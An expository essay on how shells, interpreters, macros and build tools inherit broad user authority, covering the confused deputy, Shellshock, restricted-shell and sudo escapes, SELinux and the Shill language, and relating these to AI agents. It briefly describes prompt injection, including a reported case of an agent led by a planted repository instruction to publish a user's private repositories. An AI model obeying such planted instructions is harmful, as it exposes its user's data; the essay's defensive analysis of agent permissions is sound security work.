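# How shells, interpreters, macros and plugins were given authority, and what that suggests for AI agents

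## Programs, accounts and authority

An operating system shares a computer's files, memory and devices among the programs running on it, so it needs rules about what each program may access. Widely used systems attach those rules mainly to user accounts, so a program can open the files that the person who started it can open. This gives a program with one narrow job far more access than it needs, though someone could at least list in advance what the job requires. Nobody can write that list for a program whose job depends on what someone tells it to do. A command shell runs whatever commands a user types, a scripting runtime runs programs supplied as text, an office application runs macros (small programs inside documents), and a browser with a plugin interface loads code that other companies wrote. These programs usually ran with all of their user's rights. AI agents, which are language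 models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software, now raise the same problem.

### Accounts and inherited rights

The account model comes from time-sharing, in which many people use one expensive machine at once. *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (Ritchie and Thompson, 1978) described a version whose outline survives in Linux. Each user has a unique identification number. When a user creates a file, Unix marks it with that number, which identifies the owner, and a set of protection bits. Nine of these bits grant or withhold permission to read, write or execute the file, separately for the owner, the owner's group and everybody else. One account, the "super-user", is exempt from the usual checks.

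Those bits refer only to people and groups of people. A running program, or process, carries the user number of whoever started it, and when it starts another process, the new one gets copies of its parent's numbers, as the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)* sets out. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks those numbers when the process tries to open a file. Windows achieves much the same result with tokens. According to Microsoft's *Access tokens*, Windows creates a token when a user logs on, listing the user's identity, groups and privileges, and every process that runs on the user's behalf has a copy. A programmer who wants a process to have less authority has to request a restricted copy with some of the entries disabled.

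Systems give authority to accounts, even though programs do the damage, partly because accounts are easier to keep track of. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) points out that an access control list, the list on each file of who may use it, has to name its parties, and that somebody has to keep the names up to date. Administrators can do that for people, but processes appear and disappear all the time, so in practice systems group them under the account that started them. Miller, Yee and Shapiro knew of no system built on such lists that treated each process as a separate party.

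The other part of the explanation is that the designers were thinking mainly of several people using one machine. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), the standard early survey of the subject, treats this as its key concern. Its opening example is an airline whose reservation agents may make and cancel bookings, while boarding agents may also print the passenger list. Saltzer and Schroeder also knew that a borrowed program might leak data. Their glossary has an entry for "confinement", which means letting such a program use data while making sure that it cannot release the data. Accounts do not provide confinement, because they only protect one user from another, and the system checks a program's requests as if they came from the user who chose to run it.

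Miller and Shapiro use Solitaire as an example in *Paradigm Regained* (2003). The program only needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and keystrokes, and perhaps save a game to a file the player picks, but it runs with all of the player's authority. It could search the player's email and sell anything interesting without breaking any of the system's rules.

### Privilege, authority and least privilege

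Privilege and authority are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. A privilege, or permission, lets a program perform one kind of operation on one resource, such as reading a given file. A program's authority is wider and covers everything it can bring about, directly or through other programs that act for it.

In Miller and Shapiro's illustration, Alice has permission to read a system's password file and Bob does not. If Alice reads the file and sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read it, even though he never gets the permission and the system's tables do not change. Working out what Bob can do requires knowing both what the tables allow and how Alice behaves. Similarly, a program with no network access of its own can still send data out of the machine if it is allowed to hand web addresses to a browser. A list of permissions can therefore badly understate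 what a program can do.

A second distinction is between ambient authority and specific grants. Miller and colleagues call authority ambient when a program exercises it without selecting it. They picture a world of doors without keys, where a door opens if the person walking up to it is on the list. Unix file permissions work like this. To open a file, a program passes the file's name to the `open` function and presents no credential. The call succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. With a specific grant, the program has to hold the grant and present it.

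Unix has both styles, and Miller and Shapiro illustrate them with two commands that do the same thing. One is `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, which copies one file to another. The shell passes `cp` the two file names as strings, and `cp` must open the files itself. Since the user might have typed any names, `cp` has to be able to open any file that the user can open. When names are used this way, the least authority `cp` can work with is all of the user's authority over files.

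In the command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files first and passes `cat` two open connections to them. Those two connections are all that `cat` needs for the job. It still runs with the user's full authority, because nothing in the system takes the rest away. (A reference of this second sort, which both names a thing and carries the right to use it, is roughly what the literature calls a capability.)

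The usual standard here is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among eight design principles, saying that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the interactions among privileged programs and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone suspects misuse of a privilege. They compared it to the military rule of "need-to-know". They offered all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. If a design violates one, that is a symptom of possible trouble, and its designers should review it.

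Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether the principle calls for the least permission or the least authority, and they consider the difference enormous. The principle's phrase "the job" is more awkward for shells and similar programs, because it assumes that somebody can identify the program's job. A user of `cp` chooses only which files to copy, but a user of a shell also chooses what kind of job it does.

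### The confused deputy

The programs described so far get their rights from the person who starts them. Some programs need rights from another source, so Unix has an additional protection bit called set-user-ID. When the bit is on, the program runs with the rights of the program file's owner instead of those of the person who started it. Ritchie and Thompson give the example of a program that keeps an accounting file which no other program should read or change.

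Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how an arrangement of this kind goes wrong. Hardy calls his account a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed, and sets it about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time-sharing services.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory, so that it could record statistics on which language features people used in a file there called STAT. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had the license, the operating system let it open BILL for writing, and the debugging output overwrote the billing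 records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that code, and some people might have legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one arrived. The debugging code was correct when it was written, but became wrong when the staff added the license. To notice this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

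In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had authority from two sources, its customer and its license, but could not indicate which one it intended to use for a given write. The staff added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between the two, so that a request for BILL under the customer's hat would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and there were kinds of authority besides file access. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

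Miller and colleagues later defined a deputy in general terms as a program that has to manage authority from several sources, and a confused deputy as one that somebody has manipulated into using its authority inappropriately. Unix had a partial remedy. A set-user-ID program can always find out who invoked it, and Ritchie and Thompson left it to such programs to check their invoker's credentials. This makes every programmer who writes one responsible for the check, and Hardy thought that responsibility could not stay with them. His own answer was capabilities. He was not a neutral party, since by 1988 he worked for Key Logic, the company behind a capability-based operating system called KeyKOS, but his argument follows from the rules of the system and does not depend on his memory of events at Tymshare.

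He also mentions what he calls the companion problem, the Trojan horse. A customer who runs the compiler gives it his authority, which a malicious compiler could misuse. The two problems need different defences. Vetting a program's author may help against a Trojan horse, but it would not have helped Tymshare, whose compiler was not malicious.

### Sandboxes and security boundaries

A sandbox can restrict a program that inherits too much authority. It is an environment, enforced from outside the program, that limits what the program can reach. Sandboxing is attractive because people only have to vet the comparatively simple sandbox, not the huge and obscure program inside it.

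Researchers have used the word "sandbox" loosely. In *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing*, Maass and colleagues (2016) reviewed ten years of papers from five leading security and operating-systems conferences and found 101 that might concern sandboxes. Of these, 49 used the term and 14 defined it clearly enough to classify. Some of the 14 defined it as isolation and others as enforcing a policy. Maass and colleagues combined the two meanings, and they preferred "encapsulation" to "isolation" because a component in a sandbox often has to cooperate with things outside it to be useful. Whoever writes the sandbox's policy must then decide how much cooperation to allow, which is still difficult when a program's needs depend on its input.

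Whether people should rely on a limit depends partly on what its maker does when it fails. A security boundary is a limit whose maker treats its failure as a vulnerability to be fixed. Microsoft's published list of security boundaries for Windows includes the separation between users, between processes, between websites in the browser, and between an application in Microsoft's AppContainer sandbox and everything outside it. If someone reports a serious enough way to cross one of these boundaries, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance.

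Other protections come with no such commitment. One is User Account Control, the Windows feature that asks an administrator to consent to system-wide changes. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* says the consent prompt is not a security boundary, so a way around it is not a vulnerability. Controlled Folder Access, which guards chosen folders against applications that may be malicious, is in the same class. Microsoft regards such features as additional layers that may have limitations by design, and by default it leaves bypasses for a future version, if it addresses them at all. The list still reflects the priorities of time-sharing, since Windows promises to protect one user's files from other users but makes no comparable promise to protect them from ordinary programs that their owner runs outside a sandbox.

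### Agents with a shell

The software developer Simon Willison defines an AI agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. The user states a task in words, and the surrounding software passes it to the model with a description of the available tools. The model replies with a request to use one, and the software carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a limit on steps.

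One of those tools is often a shell. Anthropic offers a *Bash tool* to developers who build on its Claude models. The model only names a command, and the developer's application runs it in its own shell session and returns the output. The command has the rights of the account the application runs under, unless someone has confined it. Anthropic has called shell access "a foundational agent capability", and the tool can run any shell command. An earlier version of the documentation advised developers to run it in an isolated environment with minimal user permissions. The minimum is hard to determine before someone gives the agent a task, and the shell itself has the same problem.

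An agent differs from a person at a keyboard because its model chooses commands after reading files, web pages and messages in which other people may have planted instructions (prompt injection). The model is then much like Hardy's compiler, which held one party's authority while taking input from another. Yet Pirch and colleagues found that in many of the open, extensible agents they surveyed, the model, tools and file access share a single trust domain.

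Makers of shells, scripting runtimes, office suites and browsers have had decades to work on programs whose needs depend on their input. How did they handle these programs, and can we learn anything about AI agents from what they did?

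## What it means for a program to have no fixed privilege set

Every program depends on its input to some extent, but the privileges a shell needs also change with the command it is given. A calculator needs the same few privileges whatever sum its user enters, so its permissions are easy to write down.

### The definition

Let an input i be everything a program receives during one run, including the command that starts it, whatever the user types, and the contents of any files and messages it reads. Let N(i) be the set of privileges the program needs to handle i properly. Let U be the union of N(i) over all the inputs the program must handle, so a privilege belongs to U if the program needs it for at least one of those inputs.

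Suppose an administrator has to write a single list of privileges before the program runs. If the list leaves out anything in U, some legitimate run will fail, so the shortest list that lets every legitimate run succeed is U. On any one run, the program then holds U but needs only N(i). The excess, U minus N(i), does nothing for the user on that run, but the program could misuse it because of a bug or because someone misled it.

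A fixed privilege set is useful when U is not much larger than a typical N(i). When U is far larger than N(i) on almost every run, the program has no useful fixed privilege set and counts as general-purpose. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so some programs will be borderline.

The word "needs" also has to be defined. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of the add-on "skills" that people install in AI agents, counts an action as unnecessary for a given request if the user's goal is still fulfilled without it, even if the output differs. The same test works for privileges, although it can have more than one answer, since a program may be able to do a job in two ways that need different privileges.

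*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes the same gap in AI agents, using the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers keep their projects in "repositories". A common, broad type of access token gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and the tools work on every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. A narrower token would fit that task, but the next task might be to fix a failing build, which means writing code.

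### A worked example

A log-rotation program renames and compresses a computer's log files every night so that they do not fill the disk. Suppose it handles the same 40 files each time, and each file counts as one privilege. Then N(i) is 40 on every run, U is also 40, and the excess is zero. If the program handled ten more files on the last night of each month, U would rise to 50 and the excess on ordinary nights to 10, but a list of the program's privileges would still be well worth writing.

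Suppose a user asks a shell to sort one file, in an account that can read 200,000. Counting only the files to be read, N(i) is 1. Tomorrow the user may name any of the others, so U is 200,000 and the excess is 199,999. An administrator could cut the list to the 500 files the user opened last year, but the shell would then fail whenever the user named any other file.

These counts measure how badly a fixed list fits, but not the possible harm. The 199,999 spare files might all be holiday photographs, or one of them might hold the password to a company's bank account. Some privileges also allow far more than others. Deno, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, blocks access to files and the network unless the user grants it. But Linux presents some of its internal state as files, and permission to write to one of them could be equivalent to having every permission Deno offers,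 according to the Julia security advisory *JLSEC 2026 107* (2026). Deno tightened its rules in version 1.43.

Privileges that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of an agent that read a malicious instruction in a public repository, then fetched its user's private repositories and published them. Coding assistants ordinarily read strangers' text, read private data and post to the outside world, and the attack required all three. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) concludes more generally that reviewing permissions one by one can miss the risk that the whole set creates.

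### Hard cases

A backup program reads every file in an account every night. U is large, but so is N(i), so there is almost no excess, and an administrator can list the program's privileges in one line. Its privilege set is fixed but very broad. An attacker who took over the program could read every file, and trimming its privileges wouldn't prevent that, because the program needs to read them all. The list is still useful because it can leave out the power to alter the original files or to send data anywhere except the backup store.

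A text editor usually opens only a file or two at a time, but they could be any files, so like a shell it has no fixed privilege set. It is easier to handle than a shell because its needs become clear when the user picks a file, often in a dialog box, and a system can treat that choice as granting access to the file. This covers only plain editing, though. Many editors can also run shell commands or load plugins, and an editor that does so needs whatever access those commands or plugins need.

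Build tools, which turn source code into a working program, have no fixed privilege set, because a project often includes scripts for the tool to run during the build. Whoever wrote the project therefore decides what the tool will do, as with an interpreter. *Disable or Restrict Microsoft Build Engine (MSBuild.exe) (CM0130)* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that attackers have used Microsoft's build tool, MSBuild, to install remote-access software and steal credentials, and that it helps them avoid detection because Microsoft has signed it. CISA suggests disabling MSBuild, but accepts that organisations which build their own software cannot, and advises them to limit who may run it and to monitor its use.

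Whether a spreadsheet application has a fixed privilege set depends on which part of it one considers. Formulas that add up cells need nothing outside the document. Macros may open other files or start other programs, so the privileges they need depend on what their author wrote. It makes sense to treat the formula engine and the macro engine as two programs that share a window. Someone who only wants formulas can then switch off macros and lose little.

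A web browser as a whole has no fixed privilege set, because it must be able to contact any site, upload any file the user selects and save downloads wherever the user likes. The code inside a web page has much less authority, because the browser offers it only certain operations. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* contrasts Python scripts on a server, which can access arbitrary files, with a browser's JavaScript engine, which should already be in a sandbox and unable to harm the user's environment. Both languages are general-purpose, so the difference in authority comes from the environment each runs in.

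Having no fixed privilege set is different from being highly privileged, as the backup program shows. A shell in a nearly empty account has few privileges, yet nobody can say which of them the next command will need. Having no fixed set is also different from having more privileges than the job requires. Parkinson and colleagues cite a count in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, scripts that automate routine steps in a project, had more privileges than they needed. Many such scripts do much the same thing every time, so somebody could have written a tighter list for them.

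A configurable program may still have a fixed privilege set. A web server can serve any folder on any network port, but once its administrator has chosen both, the privileges it needs stay the same until someone changes the configuration. The administrator can list those privileges when choosing the settings. A shell is different because every command is in effect a new configuration, which may need different privileges.

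A program can lack a fixed privilege set without having a bug. A shell that deletes a folder on command is working correctly, and nobody can repair it so that it deletes only folders that people won't later want back. By contrast, if a flaw in a log-rotation program lets an attacker run code through it, a programmer can fix the flaw, and the list of 40 files becomes accurate again.

### Why permission to run an interpreter is permission to run anything

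Some organisations try to control software with a list of approved programs, which the operating system checks before starting each program. Suppose the list includes a Python interpreter and excludes a certain file-copying tool. Anyone who can run the interpreter can write a few lines of Python that copy files. To the operating system, this is just an approved program opening files it is allowed to open. The list controls which program files may start, but an interpreter's behaviour comes from text that the system treats as data.

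In *Computer Viruses*, an early study of programs that copy themselves into others, Cohen (1987) uses the interpreter to argue that data and programs are not fundamentally different kinds of information. The same text is data while someone edits it and a program when an interpreter runs it. Cohen thought almost any system useful for science or software development would need to be able to treat text both ways, so removing this ability is seldom an option.

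Linux scripts are a simple example of the problem. A user can run a script directly, with `./script.sh`, or pass it to the shell, with `sh script.sh`. In the first case the kernel checks whether the script may run. In the second it starts the shell, which reads the script like any other file. Linux now lets an interpreter check with the kernel whether a script would be allowed to run, so both routes give the same result if the interpreter makes that check. Typed commands have no file to check, so a separate setting indicates that interpreters should refuse them. For Windows, paulberg (2025) advises organisations that use lists of approved programs to block PowerShell, the Windows script host and MSBuild unless the business needs them, because attackers can use all three to get around the list (*Application Control for Business, Schema Definition*, a post on Microsoft's community site).

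The same difficulty affects finer-grained permissions. Deno's *Security and permissions* describes an option that lets a program start other programs, which run outside Deno's sandbox with their own permissions. A restricted script that is allowed to start `deno` can therefore launch a second copy with every permission turned on. The manual advises users to treat the option as equivalent to granting everything. Administrators face the same problem when they let someone run only an editor or an interpreter as the super-user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a rule that lets its coding agent run any Python command as essentially equivalent to allowing any shell command.

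This equivalence is limited, because an interpreter can do only what any program could do with the same authority. Code running in Deno can generate and run more code freely, but the new code has the same permissions. If someone starts an interpreter in a sandbox that contains only one folder, permission to run it is permission to do anything to that folder.

### Why inspecting the code does not settle it

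A system cannot work out which privileges a shell will use by reading its code, and so cannot grant only those in advance. The code shows only that the shell can start any program, and the privileges it will need depend on commands it has not yet received. The system could wait and inspect each script instead, but scripts take input too, so the privileges they need may also depend on what they receive later.

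Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) gives an argument about virus detection that also applies to privileges. If a procedure could examine any program and correctly report whether it will ever delete a certain file, someone could write a program that runs this procedure on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts. The program would stop if the procedure predicted that it would delete the file, and delete the file otherwise. The procedure would be wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

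*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) states the result in general form. Ensuring in advance that a program will never take some prohibited action is equivalent to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever finish, which no general method can solve. For example, if a script performs a long calculation and then deletes a file, whether it deletes the file depends on whether the calculation ends.

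The theorem rules out a perfect inspector for all programs, but useful inspectors are still possible. An inspector can reject every program that it cannot clear, although it will then reject some harmless ones. An inspector that lists privileges can include everything the program might use, although the list will then contain some excess privileges. The other option is to monitor the program as it runs and intervene just before a prohibited action. Hamlen and colleagues show that such monitoring can enforce policies that inspection in advance cannot, although it may stop a program halfway through and leave work to undo. Monitoring also requires a rule about what to prohibit. A monitor can prevent a shell from opening a file, but it cannot determine from the request alone whether the user wanted the file opened.

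Researchers disagree about how far this matters for AI agents. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so a system can compute the permissions for each task when it assigns the work. In the notation above, the system would estimate N(i) for every run instead of granting U. Companies could never set up an employee's access afresh for every task.

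*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) is less hopeful about who would write the policy, because an agent has no developer who can do it, only a user who describes a task in ordinary language and may know nothing about security. Parkinson and colleagues add that an agent may discover new subgoals as it works, and that estimates of the access a task needs can turn out too narrow or too broad. How well that access can be estimated probably depends on the task. A request to summarise the issues in a named repository identifies what the agent needs, while a request to fix a failing build does not, since the cause may be in files nobody has looked at yet. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that protection becomes much more complicated once running programs can request changes to their own access.

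### The possible responses

If nobody can write a good list of privileges in advance, the simplest response is to give the program all of the user's authority and accept the excess. Another is to ask the user, who may know what a particular run requires, each time the program requests a new privilege. The system can also vet the source of the code, granting the same broad authority but only to code from people the user or the maker trusts.

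Other responses reduce what the code can do. A designer can remove the language's operations for reaching files, the network or other programs, or can leave the language alone and let the code run freely within limits enforced from outside. Whoever makes a request can also include access to specific resources, much as the shell opens two files and passes them to `cat`.

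## Inheriting the user's authority: command shells

A Unix shell gives each command it starts all the rights of the account the shell runs under. Unix passes these rights on by default, so a shell would have to do extra work to take any of them away.

### How a command gets its rights

When a user types `sort names.txt`, the shell copies itself with a system call named `fork`. The copy, or child, inherits the shell's user and group numbers, then calls `execve` to replace the program it is running with `sort`. The Linux man-pages' *execve* (2026) explains that this does not create another process. The child keeps its process number and most other attributes, including its user's identity unless the new program's file has the set-user-ID bit. Files that were already open normally stay open, which is how `cat < foo.txt` receives its input.

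Between `fork` and `execve`, the child is still running the shell's own code, so this would be a natural time to remove the rights that `sort` does not need. But traditional Unix gives an ordinary user's process no way to give up access to some of that user's files. The shell also lacks information about which files `sort` needs, because nothing in the command marks `names.txt` as a file rather than, for example, a word to search for.

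Scripts work the same way. The first line of a script names its interpreter, as in `#!/bin/sh`. The kernel starts that interpreter and passes it the script's path. The interpreter then starts the commands in the script, and each inherits the same rights.

### The shell as the user's hand

One can reasonably argue that a shell needs no limits of its own. It acts only on its user's commands, and the user is entitled to do everything the account may do, so a limit on the shell could only block actions the user is entitled to take.

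The argument works best for someone typing familiar commands on their own computer. Even then, it doesn't account for mistakes, since someone entitled to delete a folder may do so by accident. But a limit that caught such mistakes would also hinder deliberate deletions.

The Linux Documentation Project's programming guide *Shell Scripting Languages (sh and csh Derivatives)* accepts shell programs under similar conditions, namely that they run with an ordinary user's rights and take no untrusted data. It criticizes command shells in general because their designers wanted to do things automatically for a person at a terminal and were not defending against a determined attacker.

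### Commands the user did not choose

A downloaded script is the simplest case in which a shell acts on someone else's commands. The user types one line, such as `sh install.sh`, and the shell runs commands that a stranger wrote. The user chose to run the script but may not know what it contains. Reading it first helps, but the script may start other programs whose code the user would also have to read.

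File names can also change what a command does. Suppose a user types `rm *` to delete the files in a folder, and somebody has put a file there named `-r`. The shell replaces the asterisk with the names of everything in the folder, so `rm` receives `-r` as an argument and treats it as the option to delete subfolders and their contents, which the user did not ask for.

Names that contain spaces, line breaks or characters with a special meaning to the shell cause similar trouble. The Linux Documentation Project recommends putting quotation marks around every file name and writing `--` before the names to mark the end of the options. It also suggests separating names with a zero byte, which cannot occur in a file name, but the option for this differs between programs (`-print0` in `find`, `-z` in `sort` and `--null` in `tar`). These precautions work, but the author of every script has to remember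 them.

The Shellshock flaw of 2014 let strangers give commands to a shell without any script or file of their own. Unix programs use environment variables, which are named pieces of text, to pass settings to the programs they start. Bash, the usual shell on Linux, also used them to pass functions from one copy of itself to another, and treated any value that began with `() {` as a function definition. Bash ran any text after the end of the definition as commands. The flaw affected version 4.3 and earlier, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *GNU Bash shell executes commands in exported functions in environment variables* (2014).

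This mattered because many programs put text from strangers into environment variables. Some web servers copied parts of each visitor's request into these variables before starting a script. If the script used Bash, a visitor could put a command in the request and Bash would run it with all the authority of the web server's account. The official description, in INCIBE's *CVE-2014-6271* (2014), also lists scripts run by software that sets up network connections, and a feature of the remote-login program OpenSSH that restricts a user to one chosen command. The first fix was incomplete, and the remaining flaw received a second vulnerability number.

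Chazelas's *Shellshock timeline* traces the exporting of functions to a change that Bash's author logged in August 1989, before web servers existed. A shell's environment then came mostly from its own user's programs, so assuming it was safe made some sense. Other programmers later connected Bash to the network, and the assumption stopped being true even though that part of Bash had not changed.

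Shellshock was a coding error, and correct code would have ignored the extra text, but it still bears on how much authority a shell should have. The error was so serious because whoever exploited it could do everything the account could do. The patches changed only how Bash read its environment and left that authority unchanged.

### Scripts that run with another account's rights

The argument for an unlimited shell also assumes that the user is entitled to the shell's authority. A set-user-ID script would break this assumption by running with its owner's rights, no matter who started it. Linux ignores the set-user-ID bit on scripts, which *Secure Programming for Linux and Unix HOWTO* attributes to a race between the kernel and an attacker.

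jason-tuhs (2019), in *Set-uid shell scripts*, a post on a Unix history mailing list, quotes an explanation of the race. The attacker makes a link to a set-user-ID script and runs the script through the link. The kernel opens the file, finds the name of the interpreter on the first line, and starts the interpreter with the owner's rights. The interpreter then opens the file again by name. If the attacker has meanwhile replaced the link with a file of their own, the interpreter runs the attacker's commands with the owner's rights.

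Some systems closed this gap by giving the interpreter the file that the kernel had already opened. Wagner (1995) pointed out in *SUID shell scripts, questions?* that this removes the race but leaves other problems, because the person who starts the script still controls its environment. For example, the variable `PATH` lists the folders in which a shell looks for commands. An attacker could set it to a folder containing a malicious program named `ls`, and a carelessly written script that calls `ls` would then run that program. Wagner thought set-user-ID scripts for one shell, csh, could not be made safe, because a command hidden in the terminal-type variable could be enough to take them over.

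The usual advice is to use another language to write a small set-user-ID program that cleans up the environment and then starts the script. The code that runs before the shell is then short and has one job, so the programmer can check it more easily.

### Restricted shells and sudo

Another approach is to remove some of the shell's features. Starting Bash under the name `rbash` makes it a restricted shell. According to Debian's copy of *The Restricted Shell*, a section of the Bash manual, the user then cannot change folder, change `PATH`, run a command by its full path, send output to a file with `>`, or turn the restrictions off. This is meant to limit the user to the programs in the folders that an administrator has put in `PATH`.

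These rules apply only to what the shell itself does. If the administrator allows `cat`, the user can still run `cat /etc/passwd`, because `cat` inherits the account's rights and `rbash` does not check which files a command's arguments name. If the allowed programs include an editor that can start a shell, the user can open an unrestricted shell from it. The restrictions also begin only after Bash has read its startup files, so a user who can edit one of those files can use it to run any command.

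The manual describes another gap. When a user runs a shell script, `rbash` lifts the restrictions in the shell that executes it. GNU, the project that maintains Bash, says restricted mode is only one part of a useful restricted environment. It advises administrators to allow only a few verified commands and to start users in a folder they cannot write to. It also says modern systems have more secure methods, such as containers, which enforce limits from outside the shell.

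The `sudo` command raises the same difficulty with higher stakes. It lets an administrator list commands that a user may run as another account, often root, the Unix super-user. Arch Linux's copy of the manual for these lists warns that a program started by `sudo` is free to run others. Editors, mail programs and viewers that show text one page at a time can often open a shell, and if the program is running as root, the shell will too. Administrators could allow only programs that cannot open a shell, but so many can that the manual calls this approach "often unworkable".

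`sudo` has partial remedies. Its `noexec` setting stops a program from starting other programs. Its `intercept` setting checks each command the program tries to run against the administrator's list, although some programs do not work properly with it. Neither setting controls which files the program itself reads and writes, so an editor running as root could still overwrite the system's password file.

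For editing, the manual recommends `sudoedit`. It makes a temporary copy of the protected file, runs the editor on the copy with the user's ordinary rights, and writes the result back to the original when the user has finished. Any shell started from the editor therefore lacks root's authority. Only the copying needs that authority, and copying one named file requires a fixed privilege set. Administrators still should not grant `sudoedit` for a file in a folder the user can write to, since the user might replace the file with a link to another one.

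### Why SELinux leaves users unconfined

SELinux, which began at the US National Security Agency (NSA), adds a second set of rules to Linux. It places each process in a "domain", and a policy defines what processes in that domain may do, whatever account they run under. An administrator could therefore give a user's shell less authority than the user has, but in most installations nobody does.

Fedora, a version of Linux sponsored by Red Hat, tried a strict policy from the NSA in 2004. In *What is SELinux targeted policy?*, Walsh (2004) recalled that his team at Red Hat found hundreds of problems in it, and that the system clashed with the unexpected ways users had customised their computers. The team switched to a "targeted" policy, which confined nine background services and left most other processes in a domain called `unconfined_t`, where the ordinary Unix rules apply. *Inside SELinux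 on Fedora Core 3* (Edge, 2004) quotes Fedora's explanation that one strict policy could not feasibly fit so many different environments.

Edge also looked at the policy for one of the nine services, the program that keeps the computer's clock correct. The policy specified the files the program used, its network port, its access to a source of random numbers and more. The list was long for such a simple program, but somebody could write it once and distribute it to everyone, because the program does much the same thing on every computer. To write such a policy for a login shell, somebody would have to decide what all of Fedora's users would want to do.

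The policy even lets users bypass the confinement of some services. Fedora Project Wiki's *How does SELinux enforce policy?* explains that a web server is confined if the system's startup scripts launch it, but unconfined if a user starts it from a shell. This exception is meant to avoid confusion, because most confined programs aren't allowed to write to the terminal or to users' home folders. An administrator who ran one by hand to test it would see no output and might not understand why.

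Under this arrangement, the system trusts every command a user runs, according to Gentoo Wiki's *What is this unconfined thingie (and tell me about attributes)?*, and SELinux mainly guards against network attacks. Version 10 of Red Hat's Linux still assigns all users, including administrators, to the unconfined category by default, according to Red Hat's *Managing confined and unconfined users*.

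Fedora's experience is good evidence that one list cannot suit everybody's shell, but it does not show that shells cannot be confined. Red Hat also provides confined categories of user, which an organisation can assign to people whose work it knows well. However, these limits depend on the person's role, so a script that the person downloads can do anything the role allows.

### Shill, a shell language with declared limits

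The strongest evidence that scripts can work without their user's full authority comes from a research project at Harvard. *SHILL* (Moore, Dimoulas and colleagues, 2014) presents a scripting language in which each script declares what it may access. Shill is for writing scripts that start other programs, not for typing commands interactively.

A Shill script can reach files only through capabilities, which are references that carry the right of access with them. Its caller gives it these capabilities, whereas `cp` opens files by name. From a capability for a folder, the script can get capabilities for the things inside, but not for the folder above.

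Each script comes with a contract that lists the capabilities it needs and what it may do with each. Moore and colleagues use the example of a script that grades students' programming homework. Its contract lists one student's submission and a folder of tests, both read-only. It also lists a working folder in which the script may create subfolders and do anything inside them, a file for recording the grade, and a bundle of the capabilities needed to run the compiler. Someone who reads those few lines can conclude, without reading the script or the student's code that it will run, that the script will not read another student's work, alter the tests or use the network.

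Shill enforces the contract while the script runs. If the script tries to write to a read-only file, Shill stops it and identifies the part of the program that broke the contract. Ordinary programs that the script starts, such as a compiler, run unmodified in a sandbox inside the FreeBSD operating system. The sandbox allows an operation only if the user's account permits it and the script has passed on a suitable capability.

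The initial capabilities come from a second kind of script, which has all of the user's authority. Shill gives these scripts a very small language. They can turn file names into capabilities and pass them to other scripts, but they have no loops or conditions, and they leave the task itself to the other scripts.

Moore and colleagues tested the language on four tasks:

- **Grading homework.** They first put an existing 61-line Bash script in a sandbox, using two Shill scripts of 22 lines each. They then rewrote the grader in Shill, in 78 lines plus 16 to start it. The rewritten version also kept each student's work separate from everyone else's while grading it.
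- **Installing the Emacs text editor.** Only the function that downloaded the source code could use the network, and only the one that installed the program could write to the installation folder.
- **Running the Apache web server.** The server could read its settings and web pages, write to its logs and use the network.
- **Searching source code.** The script examined 57,817 files and ran a search program on the roughly 15,000 that contained C code.

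Writing the contracts took some trial and error. While writing the grader, Moore and colleagues forgot one permission on the submissions folder, and then found that the compiler needed a library folder and a place for temporary files. Even `cat` needs eight supporting files besides its input, its output and the program itself. Shill has library functions that collect most of these automatically.

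They ran each task 50 times with and without Shill. In most cases the slowdown was at most 21%, and the rewritten grader took 13% longer. A few cases slowed down much more. Uninstalling Emacs in a sandbox took 6.6 times as long, but still only 0.82 seconds, most of it spent starting the language they had built Shill in. The finer-grained version of the search took six times as long, about a minute, partly because it created a separate sandbox for each file it searched.

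So a general-purpose scripting language can work without full user authority if whoever calls a script supplies the access for that run. Shill needs a list of permissions for each script, not one for everything a shell might ever do, and the script's author is in a good position to write it. Users still have to read the contract and decide whether it is reasonable, since a malicious author could ask for too much. The evidence is limited to four tasks that Shill's designers chose and programmed, all with needs they could work out beforehand. It does not show how well other people would cope with writing contracts, or what to do about commands that a person makes up at the keyboard.

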